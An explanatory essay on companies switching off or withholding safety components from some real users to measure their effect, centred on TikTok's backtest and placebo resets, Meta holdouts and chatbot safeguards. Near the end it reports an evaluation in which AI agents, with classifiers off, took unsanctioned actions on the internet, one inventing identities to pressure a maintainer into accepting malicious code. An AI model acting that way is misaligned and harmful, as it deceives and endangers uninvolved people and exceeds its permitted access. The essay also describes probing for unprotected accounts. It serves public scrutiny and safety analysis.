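# Switching Off Safety Components in Live AI Systems to Measure Their Effect

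## What it means to switch off a safety component in a live system

A safety component is a part of a deployed AI system that exists to prevent harm, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous answers or a limit on how often a video feed repeats distressing material. Companies sometimes disable or withhold one for some real users, leave it running for everyone else, and compare what happens to the two groups. This practice is live ablation, though the companies use other terms. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* uses "holdout" for a group of users or a set of content that a company deliberately leaves without a component it applies to the rest. TikTok uses "backtest" for a holdout that stays on the old version after most users have received a change. The practice drew wide attention in August 2026 because of a TikTok test that withheld a recommendation safeguard from 10% of the app's US users, according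 to a confidential company document cited in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026).

### Safety components in chatbots and feeds

On Claude.ai, the website for the chatbot Claude, Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen. When the classifier detects talk of suicide or self-harm, a banner points the user to a helpline or a trained professional. A separate model writes the answers. It is trained in how to respond to someone in distress, and it reads a "system prompt", a set of standing instructions, before each conversation. If Anthropic turned the classifier off, the banner would no longer appear, but the model writing the answers would still respond to distress as it was trained to.

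Most chatbots have several such layers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) lists the ones in ChatGPT: training that steers the model away from self-harm instructions and towards hotlines, classifiers that block replies that violate this training, break reminders in very long sessions, and human reviewers for users who seem to be planning to hurt others. When developers build on its models, OpenAI may also hold back answers to suspicious users while it runs extra checks.

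A recommendation feed works differently, because the user mostly watches and says little. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that TikTok's main feed starts from inferences about implicit signals, whereas older social networks asked new users to choose friends or accounts to follow. Such a feed can keep serving one subject, and the safeguard in the TikTok case addressed that problem. Tubefilter (2026) quotes the company's description of material that "may be fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters". The safeguard therefore has to judge a sequence of videos, while a content classifier can judge one item at a time. If the safeguard is missing, a reviewer who checks the user's videos one by one may find little that breaks a rule.

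### Why a company would remove something to study it

The word ablation comes from biology, where it means removing tissue. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) recalls that neuroscientists learned much of what they first knew about brain regions from patients with damage to them. The computer scientist Allen Newell carried the idea over to AI in 1975, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The usual procedure is to take out one component, keep all the others, run the system again and record how far the result moves. That movement is the component's marginal contribution. (Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also speak of ablation when they knock out part of a model's internal machinery, as in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). That is a different activity, and no product or user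 need be involved.)

A company has to remove the component to measure its effect. While the component is running, the company can count the crisis banners shown and the clicks on them, but not the people who would have come to harm without a banner, because everyone who needed one was shown one.

Comparing users before and after the component acts doesn't solve this either. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) studied how people on ChangeMyView, an online debating forum, behaved after moderators deleted their comments. A before-and-after analysis showed significant changes on several measures, but for three of the paper's hypotheses, a stricter analysis did not show that the deletions caused those changes. People may write such comments during a quarrel, and the quarrel could explain their later behavior.

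Random assignment avoids the problem. A computer randomly places each user in the on group, which has the working component, or the off group, which does not. With enough users, the two groups will be nearly alike in age, mood, habits and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. If their outcomes then differ by more than chance would produce, the component is the likely cause.

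*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two experiments of this kind on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In the first, from 2022, a filter hid offensive comments from half the users (the on group), while the other half (the off group) saw everything. The filter had no detectable effect on visits. Average visits rose from 23.4 before the filter was introduced to 25.3 afterwards in the on group, and from 23.0 to 25.0 in the off group. Without the off group for comparison, the rise in the on group could be mistaken for an effect of the filter.

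### Five forms of live ablation

A company can take a component away from the off group in several ways.

- It can disable a component that already exists. In a lawsuit covered by The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment*, New York alleges that TikTok picked users at random and turned off features that limited their exposure to harmful content.
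- It can withhold a new component from some users while others receive it, as Nextdoor did with its filter.
- It can delay enforcement. Meta leaves a small share of rule-breaking content in place for up to 28 days before acting on it, though it never does this with severe violations such as child exploitation imagery.
- It can give users a placebo control, which looks as if it works but has its function disabled. New York alleges that TikTok did this with Algo Refresh, a tool for resetting recommendations. TikTok replies that the state mischaracterises how the tool works.
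- It can lower a component's strictness. In its second trial Nextdoor hid posts that scored 0.70 or more on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. A company could raise that bar to 0.90 for some users, and the filter would then hide fewer posts from them.

In August 2026, two US senators used nearly the same list in a letter to TikTok. They asked the company to identify every US experiment in which it had "withheld, disabled, delayed, or reduced" a protection (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026). They did not ask about placebo controls, and the allegation about those controls became public only in October.

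The line between disabling and withholding is less clear than the list suggests. New York describes TikTok's best-known test as turning features off, while Carville and Mekelburg, in *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features*, describe it as withholding a new one. They also quote a court filing in which TikTok confirmed that some traffic in its tests may have "continued to receive the original experience" and denied that this made the platform less safe for those users. Users in such a group have lost nothing compared with their own feed the week before, but compared with other users on the same day, they lack a protection that the company had ready. Disabling and withholding give much the same measurement, since in both cases the groups differ by one component.

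Delay and placebo are more unusual. Meta holds out posts rather than people, so no fixed group goes without the protection, and anyone who comes across a held-out post is exposed to it. A placebo withholds the protection and also misleads the user, who has asked for help, thinks it has arrived, and may stop looking for it elsewhere.

### Tests with no users in them

Companies run many similar comparisons as offline ablations, using test data or simulation so that no real user goes without the safety component. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a test that comes close to this. OpenAI had built "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones, and it tested the new system on conversations designed to emulate high-risk situations. On the default model of the time, safe responses improved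 by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI had also trained the model to use context more carefully, so these gains can't be credited to the summaries alone. For everyday chats, it compared responses with and without the summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference.

A laboratory test of a model with its safeguards off is different again, because its purpose is usually to find out how the model behaves without them. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies. Measuring what the system prompt adds would take a second run with the prompt in place.

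Some laboratory work compares guarded and unguarded systems. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to get eight answers about chemical weapons past the company's classifiers. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. Anthropic also graded the extracted answers against those of a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and the extracted answers scored lower on average on seven of the eight questions. The same report mentions that some customers, after manual vetting, use models without these classifiers because their work requires it. Real users then lack a safety component, but this isn't live ablation, because Anthropic presents it as an exemption for business need and nobody is measuring an effect.

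Developers have reason to involve users because offline tests often don't settle what effect a safety component has. Anthropic warns that the classifiers in its public challenge were earlier versions, that the deployed ones are smaller, and that the deployed system might therefore be less robust. Safeguards can also work less well in longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single test messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of longer simulated conversations. OpenAI has likewise acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange goes on. The best argument for measuring in the live product is that real users have long, strange conversations that nobody wrote a test for.

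### What there is to find out

A safety component may not work. Silicon's *TikTok Aware Design Harmful To Children, Complaint Says* reports Kentucky's claim in a lawsuit that an internal TikTok experiment on time-limit prompts cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok said it stood by its efforts to protect children. A component may also act too late. Researchers at Northeastern University (2025) found that posts Facebook removed had already reached at least three-quarters of their predicted audience. Nextdoor's first filter acted only after a member had reported a comment, and it cut views of offensive comments by 12%. The second version scored posts almost as soon as they appeared and cut views of offensive ones by 95%.

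Whether the second filter worked depends on its purpose. It clearly reduced the number of offensive posts people saw, but Grüning and Katsaros found no effect on any of thirteen further measures of whether people wrote fewer such posts or took part more. They also note that such evidence is rare for a tool that nearly every large platform uses.

A component can also block harmless use. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives Meta's own figures for the third quarter of 2025, when more than 90% of enforcement actions on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. That still left more than 36 million mistakes on Facebook in three months. Such mistakes are a weaker reason for live ablation than they first appear, because a company can estimate them by having people review a sample of what it blocked, without leaving any user unprotected.

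Duplication is harder to detect by inspection. If ChatGPT's training already makes the model refuse nearly everything that a blocking classifier would catch, the classifier adds delay and errors for very little safety. Removing it and measuring the effect would show this. But if two components would each stop the same dangerous answer, removing either one changes nothing, while removing both lets the answer through. A marginal contribution of zero therefore means only that the component is redundant while the others are running. A guide to experimental practice, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), warns that an ablation does not establish that components are independent, or that no further component could be removed without harm.

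Companies also have to choose between safeguards. A leaked Facebook plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, proposed testing three changes to the feed for a month in countries at risk of violence to learn which best reduced inflammatory content. The plan called for a 1% control group.

Even the senators who criticized TikTok concede in their letter that "testing for effectiveness is common practice". They were disturbed that TikTok appeared to be asking how the safeguard would affect engagement. It is hard to see why a user should bear a risk so that the company can learn how much engagement it loses to safety.

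### Learning about harm by allowing it

All of these reasons run into the same difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company turns off a crisis safeguard for one million users and leaves it on for another million. It then counts 50 serious incidents in the off group and 40 in the on group. The safeguard's marginal contribution is 10 incidents per million users. The excess harms, meaning the harmful events in the off group beyond those expected had the component been on, are

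excess harms = (number of users in the off group) × (rate in the off group − rate in the on group)

which here also comes to 10. The evidence that the safeguard works consists of ten incidents that it would have prevented. If it had turned out to be useless, the test would have cost users nothing, but the company could not have known that beforehand, or it would have had no need of the test. And because serious harms are rare, a small off group will often be too small to show a difference.

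A company can make such a test less dangerous by measuring something that comes earlier than the harm. Nextdoor counted views of offensive posts, which are unpleasant but seldom dangerous. The company must then assume how exposure leads to injury, and for suicide and eating disorders that link is disputed. It can also keep the worst material out of the test, as Meta does. That protects people, but it means Meta's holdouts can't be used to measure how much harm enforcement prevents in the cases where failure would be most serious.

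## Documented tests at TikTok and Meta

On 16 December 2021, TikTok announced the safeguard at the center of its best-known test. According to TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021), the main feed already avoided showing two videos in a row from the same creator or with the same sound. The company was testing ways to avoid showing several videos in a row on one subject, such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups. It was also working on a way to detect when a person was watching mostly a few kinds of video that broke no rules but could have a negative effect, such as videos about loneliness or weight loss.

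TikTok disclosed that it was running a test but, as Engadget's *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* points out, did not say that it planned to keep the safeguard from millions of people to measure the effect on engagement. Readers of the announcement would probably have pictured a few early users trying the new feed. Few would have guessed that a large group would stay on the old feed after everyone else had moved.

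### The backtest

TikTok gave the safer feed to most of its US users and kept 10% on the old version, a group that Bloomberg estimated at about 15 million people. TikTok chose the group at random and did not exclude minors. Nearly everything known about this test comes from one confidential company document, which TikTok handed over in litigation and a court then sealed. Bloomberg Businessweek reported the document's contents in August 2026.

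Two later sources are less independent than they seem. The letter that two U.S. senators (2026) sent to TikTok takes its facts about the test from Bloomberg's article. According to Carville and Mekelburg, New York also attributes the new claims in its lawsuit to that article. However, The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* reports that TikTok describes the 2022 test as routine, which in effect confirms that it took place.

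Carville and Mekelburg date the start of the test to 2021, while Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* says that TikTok developed the safeguard in late 2021 and began to roll it out, excluding the 10%, in early 2022. Either way, the test began within months of a Senate hearing on 26 October 2021, where senators questioned TikTok about feeds that draw young users into material on extreme dieting and eating disorders.

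TikTok wanted to know how much, if at all, the safeguard would reduce use of the app. Any drop would appear as a gap between the two groups in daily active users (DAU) and in "stickiness", a measure of how reliably users come back. Carville quotes the document, which describes the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU". Whoever wrote that accepted that leaving people out meant giving up some safety. But they wrote it more than a year after the test began, so it may reflect how the company later explained the decision rather than how anyone made it at the time.

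The test ran for up to a year. An engagement test may need that long because people can take months to gradually stop using an app. A year would be much harder to justify for testing whether the safeguard worked, since TikTok could have counted within days how many repetitive videos each group was seeing. TikTok had not published the results on either point as of August 2026, when the senators were still asking for them.

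### The review of one account

On 25 January 2022, TikTok randomly assigned the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York, to the off group. He died by suicide on 18 February.

TikTok reviewed his account in March 2023, after Businessweek asked the company about teen safety. That 14-page review is the sealed document. TikTok's staff looked at the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. They found that about 5,500 (73%) had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break the app's rules. Nearly 10%, or about 750, did break the rules, mostly those on suicide and self-harm, and TikTok should have removed them.

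These two numbers relate to different safety components. The safeguard missing from the backtest was meant for the 5,500. The other 750 had got past TikTok's ordinary content moderation, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the backtest switched that moderation off. The missing safeguard may help explain why so many rule-breaking videos reached one person, but not why they were on the platform.

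The reviewers concluded that the account "fell into a filter bubble", meaning that its feed had narrowed to one kind of material. They also wrote that the company's strategies against such bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design". So TikTok knew by March 2023 that its own test had left this account without the safeguard.

The document made two recommendations. TikTok should cut the off group from 10% of US users to under 1%, and it should end such a test after seven days instead of running it for up to a year. Even a 1% group, the reviewers noted, would leave at least 1.8 million people in the US without the update. (That figure implies about 180 million US users, more than the 150 million behind Bloomberg's estimate of the off group, so either the audience had grown by 2023 or the two counts include different accounts.)

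Neither recommendation would have kept minors out of the test. Under the reviewers' design, TikTok could still have selected a 16-year-old who was watching videos about suicide, and he would have spent a week without the safeguard. His chance of being selected would have fallen from one in ten to less than one in a hundred. The design would have greatly reduced the risk to any one teenager, but only by reducing the number of people exposed.

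A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team, who worked at the company while the test was running, told Bloomberg he had not known about it. He said A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on two groups of users, are common in the industry, but this one used too large a group and should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. TikTok did not respond to these points directly. The lack of those exclusions seems to me the hardest criticism to answer, because making them would have taken TikTok little effort.

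 An engagement test on adults alone would still have had millions of people in it.

### Whether the test caused his death

The review does not establish that the backtest caused Chase Nasca's death, as Biometric Update also notes. It describes what his account received without the safeguard, but not what it would have received with it. The safeguard might have cut the share of sad or troubled videos from 73% to 20%, or only to 60%, and data from a single user in the off group cannot show which. The published figures also cover only his last two weeks, all during the test, so they do not show what his feed was like before 25 January.

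It is also unclear whether the feed or his distress came first. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the letter's two signatories, told Carville that he had been a happy boy with no mental health issues and that the feed changed him within a short time. But the feed responds to what people watch. A teenager who is already becoming depressed may linger on sad videos, and the feed will supply more of them, which may make the depression worse. If that happened here, the feed did not start his distress, though the safeguard existed to interrupt this kind of loop.

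TikTok could address the first of these problems better than any outsider could. Because it assigned users at random, it could compare how much distressing material similar teenagers saw in the two groups. This would show how the safeguard affected exposure, but it would not establish the cause of any one death.

The same gap in the evidence also weakens TikTok's position. In written answers to Congress dated May 2023, the company said it "does not believe that use of the platform has caused users to commit suicide". It had finished its review of the account two months earlier, and nothing reported from that review supports this belief more than the opposite one.

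### What TikTok told others

Those written answers did not mention the backtest. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, had testified to Congress about two weeks after the internal review, with Chase Nasca's parents in the room. He called teenagers' safety "a core priority". It isn't clear whether he knew of the test by then, and the senators have asked him. They also complain that when their subcommittee requested TikTok's research on teenage mental health in 2021, the company sent reports that were already public and screenshots of its website.

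Since the story broke, TikTok has said that it is deeply committed to its users' safety, invests heavily in detecting and removing harmful content, and has refined its testing since 2022. In the coverage of its statements, it has not said whether it adopted the limits of 1% and seven days.

In court, New York says that TikTok gave the users without the safeguard an experience it had made "less safe by design". TikTok denies this. If the comparison is with the other 90% of users, the denial is true only if the safeguard had no effect, but TikTok's own reviewers linked what Chase Nasca saw to the safeguard's absence.

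### The placebo resets

Less public evidence supports the allegations about Algo Refresh, TikTok's tool for resetting recommendations. They come from New York's amended complaint, which the state filed on 31 August 2026 and a judge later unsealed. The complaint quotes internal messages, but the case is pending and TikTok broadly denies the state's claims.

TikTok launched the tool in March 2023, the same month as the internal review. New York alleges that the company ran three placebo tests of it that year. Biometric Update gives the size of each placebo group:

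- more than 19,000 users before the launch
- more than 28,000 in April
- more than 16,000 in May

The total of over 63,000 counts placements, so one person may appear more than once. According to the complaint, the users included teenagers and children, and nobody told them they were in a test. TikTok compared time spent on the app and advertising revenue between these users and those whose reset worked.

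A placebo button makes the effect of a reset easier to measure. People who press a reset button are probably unhappier with their feeds than people who don't, so comparing these groups would not isolate the effect of a reset. If TikTok had offered the button to only one group, most people in that group would never have pressed it, and the effect would have been hard to see. TikTok instead showed everyone the button and made it work for only some, so it could compare people who had all pressed it. The drawback is that everyone in the off group had tried to change what they were seeing.

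A product manager for digital well-being at TikTok objected at the time. "This feature is about algorithm transparency and control," the manager wrote in an internal chat, according to The Straits Times. "A placebo group completely conflicts with that." The manager also warned that users might find it misleading. A colleague defended the method as a common approach to product testing, in which a team keeps the visible part of a feature and disables what lies behind it. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the manager's objection to using the method on this tool, whose whole purpose was to give users control.

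These groups were tiny compared with the backtest. The largest was about 0.02% of 150 million US users, far below the 1% limit that TikTok's reviewers were recommending that spring, so a rule based on size alone would have allowed all three tests.

New York also alleges that the working version did less than promised. The state says that a reset lasted for 200 videos, after which TikTok began to use the person's earlier history again, and that personalized advertising drew on that history throughout. Chase Nasca's account averaged 540 videos a day, a rate at which 200 videos would last about nine hours. If the working version was this weak, the placebo users lost less protection by not having it, although TikTok misled them just as much. TikTok disputes the state's account of the tool and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to understand how they work in the real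 world.

### Meta's holdouts

Meta, unlike TikTok, has published a description of its practice of delaying action on a small subset of the posts that break its rules. Meta says that these holdouts help it understand how far enforcement reduces the amount of hate speech and other harmful content that people see, and where to invest next. It says nothing about engagement. The delay is at most seven days, after which Meta enforces its rules on the held-out posts as well. (Another text from the company allows up to 28 days, so Meta has evidently changed the limit at some point.)

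TikTok's reviewers also recommended a seven-day limit, but theirs would cap how long a person goes without a safeguard, while Meta's caps how long a post stays up. Meta can keep a holdout going for years by adding new posts to it. A user who follows accounts whose posts are held out could see such posts repeatedly, though they are presumably scattered over many feeds.

In the Northeastern University study, Facebook removed posts only after at least three-quarters of the people expected to see them had done so. If held-out posts spread as fast, a week is long enough for most of them to reach nearly everyone they ever would, so enforcement after that protects hardly anyone. But enforcement without the week's delay would have spared only the last quarter of the audience or less. The rest would have seen the posts anyway because ordinary enforcement is slow.

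Meta's description omits details that an outsider would need to judge the practice. It gives no figure for the "small subset". Its only example of the severe violations that Meta never holds out is child exploitation imagery, so a reader can't tell whether Meta would hold out a post that encourages self-harm, the kind of content the former TikTok team leader wanted to exclude. It is also the company's own account of its rules and includes no results from any particular test. Still, unlike TikTok's 2021 announcement, it includes a time limit and an exclusion that regulators or journalists could hold Meta to.

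### A plan for countries at risk of violence

The leaked Facebook plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, was an internal post from a team that worked on societal violence. The three changes that the team wanted to test were all limits on how posts spread:

- a speed limit, which would slow down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares
- a depth limit, which would show people fewer posts that had already passed through two or more reshares
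- a change to the ranking formula, which would stop rewarding posts for the further sharing they were likely to set off

Facebook had already made the third change for posts about civic and health topics. The team wanted to extend it to all posts because the classifier that identified civic posts missed many of them in the countries concerned. The argument for all three limits was that fact-checkers and classifiers covered these countries poorly, while a limit that ignores what a post says works equally well in every language. The team also thought such limits would be easier to defend, since Facebook would not be judging individual posts.

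The experiment was to cover 4% of users in most of the countries Facebook ranked as most at risk, excluding the US. For one month, 3% of users would be spread across the three test conditions and 1% would form the control group. The post describes a plan and does not prove that Facebook ran the test.

This design is close to the reverse of TikTok's, which gave a safeguard to 90% of users and withheld it from 10%. Facebook would have given its limits to 3% of users and left the other 97% with their existing feed, so the control group would have been no worse off than almost everyone else in the same country. Most people will find that more acceptable, and it is the usual way to test something whose effects are unknown.

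But the team thought it already knew the effects. The post says each of the three limits had "proven effects" on misinformation. When a colleague asked whether the evidence on reshare depth came only from the US, the reply was that Facebook had already applied the depth limit in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found it effective against inflammatory content. If the team was right, the plan would have left far more than a tenth of users in dangerous places without a protection that Facebook believed in. In Facebook's defense, the team had designed these limits for crises, and a permanent limit on resharing would also slow down harmless news and appeals for help. But the comparison suggests that people judge a company more harshly for holding back a safeguard it has released than for never releasing it, even when never releasing it exposes more people.

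The team would also have tracked growth by measuring how often people opened Facebook and how much they interacted there, alongside inflammatory content and misinformation. TikTok's interest in the commercial cost of a safeguard was therefore not unusual. However, that cost was one of several results the Facebook team planned to measure, whereas every account of the backtest presents it as the main purpose.

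### Chatbots

A brief search of news coverage found no chatbot developer that has disclosed a randomized test that removed a safeguard for real users. That is weak evidence about whether anyone has run one, because such tests can stay secret. The public learned of TikTok's backtest more than four years later, and only because a lawsuit forced the company to hand over a document.

Outsiders can test a chatbot themselves. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a group that rates media and technology for families, published such a test of ChatGPT for Teens, a version of the chatbot that OpenAI had announced in August with stronger protections for users under 18. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), researchers posing as teenagers tried more than 4,000 prompts, some before the launch and some after.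 Using more than a dozen new accounts, they held conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders that lasted as long as an hour, and the accounts registered as their parents' received only a handful of alerts. Clinical reviewers judged much of the crisis advice sound, but found that in many conversations the chatbot didn't refer the user to professional help when it should have. Some protections worked, such as refusing sexual role play, but others got worse after the launch.

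This kind of test can show that a safeguard fails to act without exposing real teenagers to anything, but it can't measure how much the safeguard contributes. The launch changed several protections at once, so a difference between the earlier and later conversations can't be attributed to any one of them. The teenagers are also invented, so there are no outcomes to compare.

OpenAI objected to the study, saying that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls on the accounts were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. An outside tester can't easily check this. If a developer introduces a safeguard gradually, or keeps some accounts without it as a holdout, a test account may not have the safeguard, and the tester can't easily distinguish this from a safeguard that doesn't work.

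## Who can be harmed, and how

The accounts in a live ablation belong to real people, unlike those in the Common Sense Media test. Which of these people are harmed, and whether the company can repair the harm afterwards, depends on what the disabled component did. People who have never used the product can also be harmed.

### Exposure of vulnerable users

The most obvious harm is to users who see material the component would have blocked, or who miss help it would have offered. In a feed, most users in the group without the component may notice no difference, while those who linger on distressing videos can see far more of them.

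Internal research at Meta found that teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram saw more "eating disorder adjacent" content there, such as posts that passed judgment on body types, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year, then sampled by hand what they saw over three months. This content made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. A broader set of troubling material, including posts about risky behavior and suffering, made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% of what the others saw.

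Meta's researchers stressed that they could not tell whether such posts made teenagers feel worse or whether teenagers who already felt bad looked for them. This uncertainty is a serious problem for determining whether Instagram causes distress, but it matters less here. In either case, the teenagers who saw the most of this material already reported feeling worse, so they probably have the most to lose if a company withholds a limit on it.

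The components that stay on may not help them much. Meta's existing screening tools could not detect 98.5% of the content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta had built those tools to catch posts that break its rules, and most of this material broke none, so the result is no scandal. But it does mean that a company can't assume ordinary moderation will cover for a missing safeguard of this kind. (Meta's spokesman said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products.)

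Turning the component back on ends the exposure immediately but does not undo harm already done. Most people who have had a gloomier feed for a few weeks will presumably recover, but an eating disorder can last for years and a death cannot be reversed.

### Equal odds, unequal harm

Random assignment gives every user the same chance of landing in the off group. Chase Nasca's chance was one in ten, the same as that of an adult who watched only cooking videos. Random assignment also puts roughly equal numbers of vulnerable people in two groups of the same size. If a company has 200,000 users, of whom 2,000 are at risk, and a computer randomly puts half of all users in each group, each group will contain about 1,000 people at risk, usually within about 45.

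Inside the off group, the harm is anything but even. Take those 100,000 users and suppose that all the harm falls on the 1,000 at risk. With the component on, 3% of them would come to harm, and without it 5% do. (All these numbers are invented.) That makes 50 people harmed instead of 30, or 20 excess harms. The company can describe the result in two ways:

- Averaged over the whole off group, the test added a risk of 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.
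- For a person at risk, it added a risk of 2%, or 1 in 50. For each of the other 99,000 it added nothing.

Both are correct, but nobody in the group actually faced a risk of 1 in 5,000. The two figures are linked by a simple formula:

extra risk to a person at risk = average extra risk ÷ share of users at risk

When only 1% of users are at risk, their average risk is 100 times the average across all users. A manager who approves a test because the overall average looks trivial is misjudging the danger to those users.

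The share at risk may be much smaller than 1%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 100,000 users, that would be 150 and 70 people, with some overlap. If the 20 excess harms all fell on those 150, each would face an added risk of about 13%. OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially, because such conversations are so rare that small differences in method affect the results. The estimates also cover only one week, and more people would pass through a crisis during a longer test.

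The lottery exposed vulnerable people to more added risk than others, even though nobody chose them for the off group. Before the assignment, a person at risk faced a 50% chance of an extra 2% risk, or 1 in 100 overall, while everyone else faced no extra risk. The company often has some idea who is at risk, because many safety components work by looking for signs of distress.

If the company could identify all 1,000 vulnerable people and leave them out, the test would harm nobody, but it would also show no safety benefit, because the whole benefit goes to those people. Excluding them therefore suits a test of engagement much better than a test of safety. In practice, the company would miss some of them. OpenAI notes that it has to accept false alarms to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. But a false alarm only removes one participant from the test, while a miss leaves someone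 in danger, so a company that wants to exclude vulnerable people can set a low threshold for doing so.

### Relying on protection that isn't there

People who believe a safeguard is working may drop other precautions. A parent who thinks an app filters out self-harm videos may look at the child's phone less often. The placebo resets that New York alleges pose the same danger. People who rely on a missing safeguard can end up worse off than if the company had never offered it, because they would have known they lacked that protection.

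They are also unlikely to find out. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reports complaints that the app's feed responds poorly to negative feedback, even when people click "not interested". If a control often seems to do nothing even when it works, a user has little reason to suspect that it has been disabled, and a parent has even less evidence.

People can rely on safety features that don't work even when no experiment is running. *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, is a critical review of Instagram's protections for teenagers. TribLive reports that it evaluated 47 of the 53 safety features and found that most were ineffective or no longer available. Eight worked as intended with no limitations. Meta calls the findings misleading, but Reuters reporter Horwitz writes that the news agency confirmed some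 of them with its own tests and internal Meta documents. If the review is broadly right, far more families rely on weak features in the ordinary product than any holdout would affect. A live ablation adds people who lack a protection because the company chose to switch it off.

How much people relax is uncertain. Many parents may never have heard of the feature, in which case its absence doesn't change their behavior. If people do rely on it, the company can end that reliance by telling them it is off. But telling them during the test would change how they act and spoil the measurement, so the company has a reason to keep quiet until the test ends.

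### People outside the product

Some safety components protect other people from the user. For example, a chatbot may refuse to write fraudulent messages. Suppose a company turns that refusal off for 10,000 users, and five of them are swindlers who each send a scam message to 2,000 people, so 10,000 strangers receive one. Because the number of victims can exceed the number of users in the off group, shrinking that group to 1% of users gives much less reassurance than it would if the component protected only the users themselves.

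The company may not see the damage. A fraud victim may not have an account with the company, and the loss will appear in a bank's records. If the company counts only harm to its own users, it will find no excess harm.

A recent case shows how laboratory tests can affect people who have no part in them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what the most capable models could do in a cyberattack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which AI agents, using seven different models, had to solve a security challenge on simulated networks by themselves. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the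 other two in a single run.

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept the code. It also sent messages and files directly to real people. A human reviewer recognized the code as malicious and rejected it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

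The agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical paper that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces in *Incident Report* (2026). The people it targeted had no connection to the test and had not agreed to take part. AISI could not have asked them beforehand, because nobody knew whom the agent would pick.

These were evaluations, not experiments on users. The tested configurations aren't on sale, and AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. AISI was comparing an existing challenge with a new one and reports no matching runs with the classifiers on, so the runs can't show whether the classifiers being off caused the 19 actions. Other causes are plausible. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds, although agents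 also misbehaved when they had what they needed. The actions also weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left in public.

The case shows that people outside a test can become its targets even when no customer is involved. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted. That cleanup was possible because the attack failed. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have spread to everyone who installed the software, and AISI would have had no reliable way to remove it. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

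AISI writes that it did not anticipate the extent and severity of what happened, but Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" once he knew the agents had an open connection and no classifiers. A company planning to remove a similar component from a live agent product could no longer say it had no warning.

### Someone notices the gap

Users are assigned to the off group at random, but a user can discover that an account is unprotected when the chatbot answers a request it normally refuses. The user can then save the most dangerous requests for that account or share it with others.

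Someone could also go looking. If a company assigns new accounts to the off group at random, the chance that a person who opens *n* accounts gets at least one without the component is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

where *q* is the share of accounts in the off group. With a 10% off group, ten accounts give a 65% chance. With a 1% group it takes 100 accounts to reach 63%, which is a nuisance for a person and less of one for a program that opens accounts automatically.

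There seems to be no public record of anyone exploiting a holdout in this way, so this danger is inferred. People could realistically probe for gaps, though. Horwitz reports that Reuters used simple variations on banned search terms to find material that Instagram meant to keep from teenagers. The danger also depends on which component is switched off. Users can easily detect a missing refusal, but a missing limit on repetitive videos is nearly invisible, so they are unlikely to exploit its absence but may wrongly rely on it for longer.

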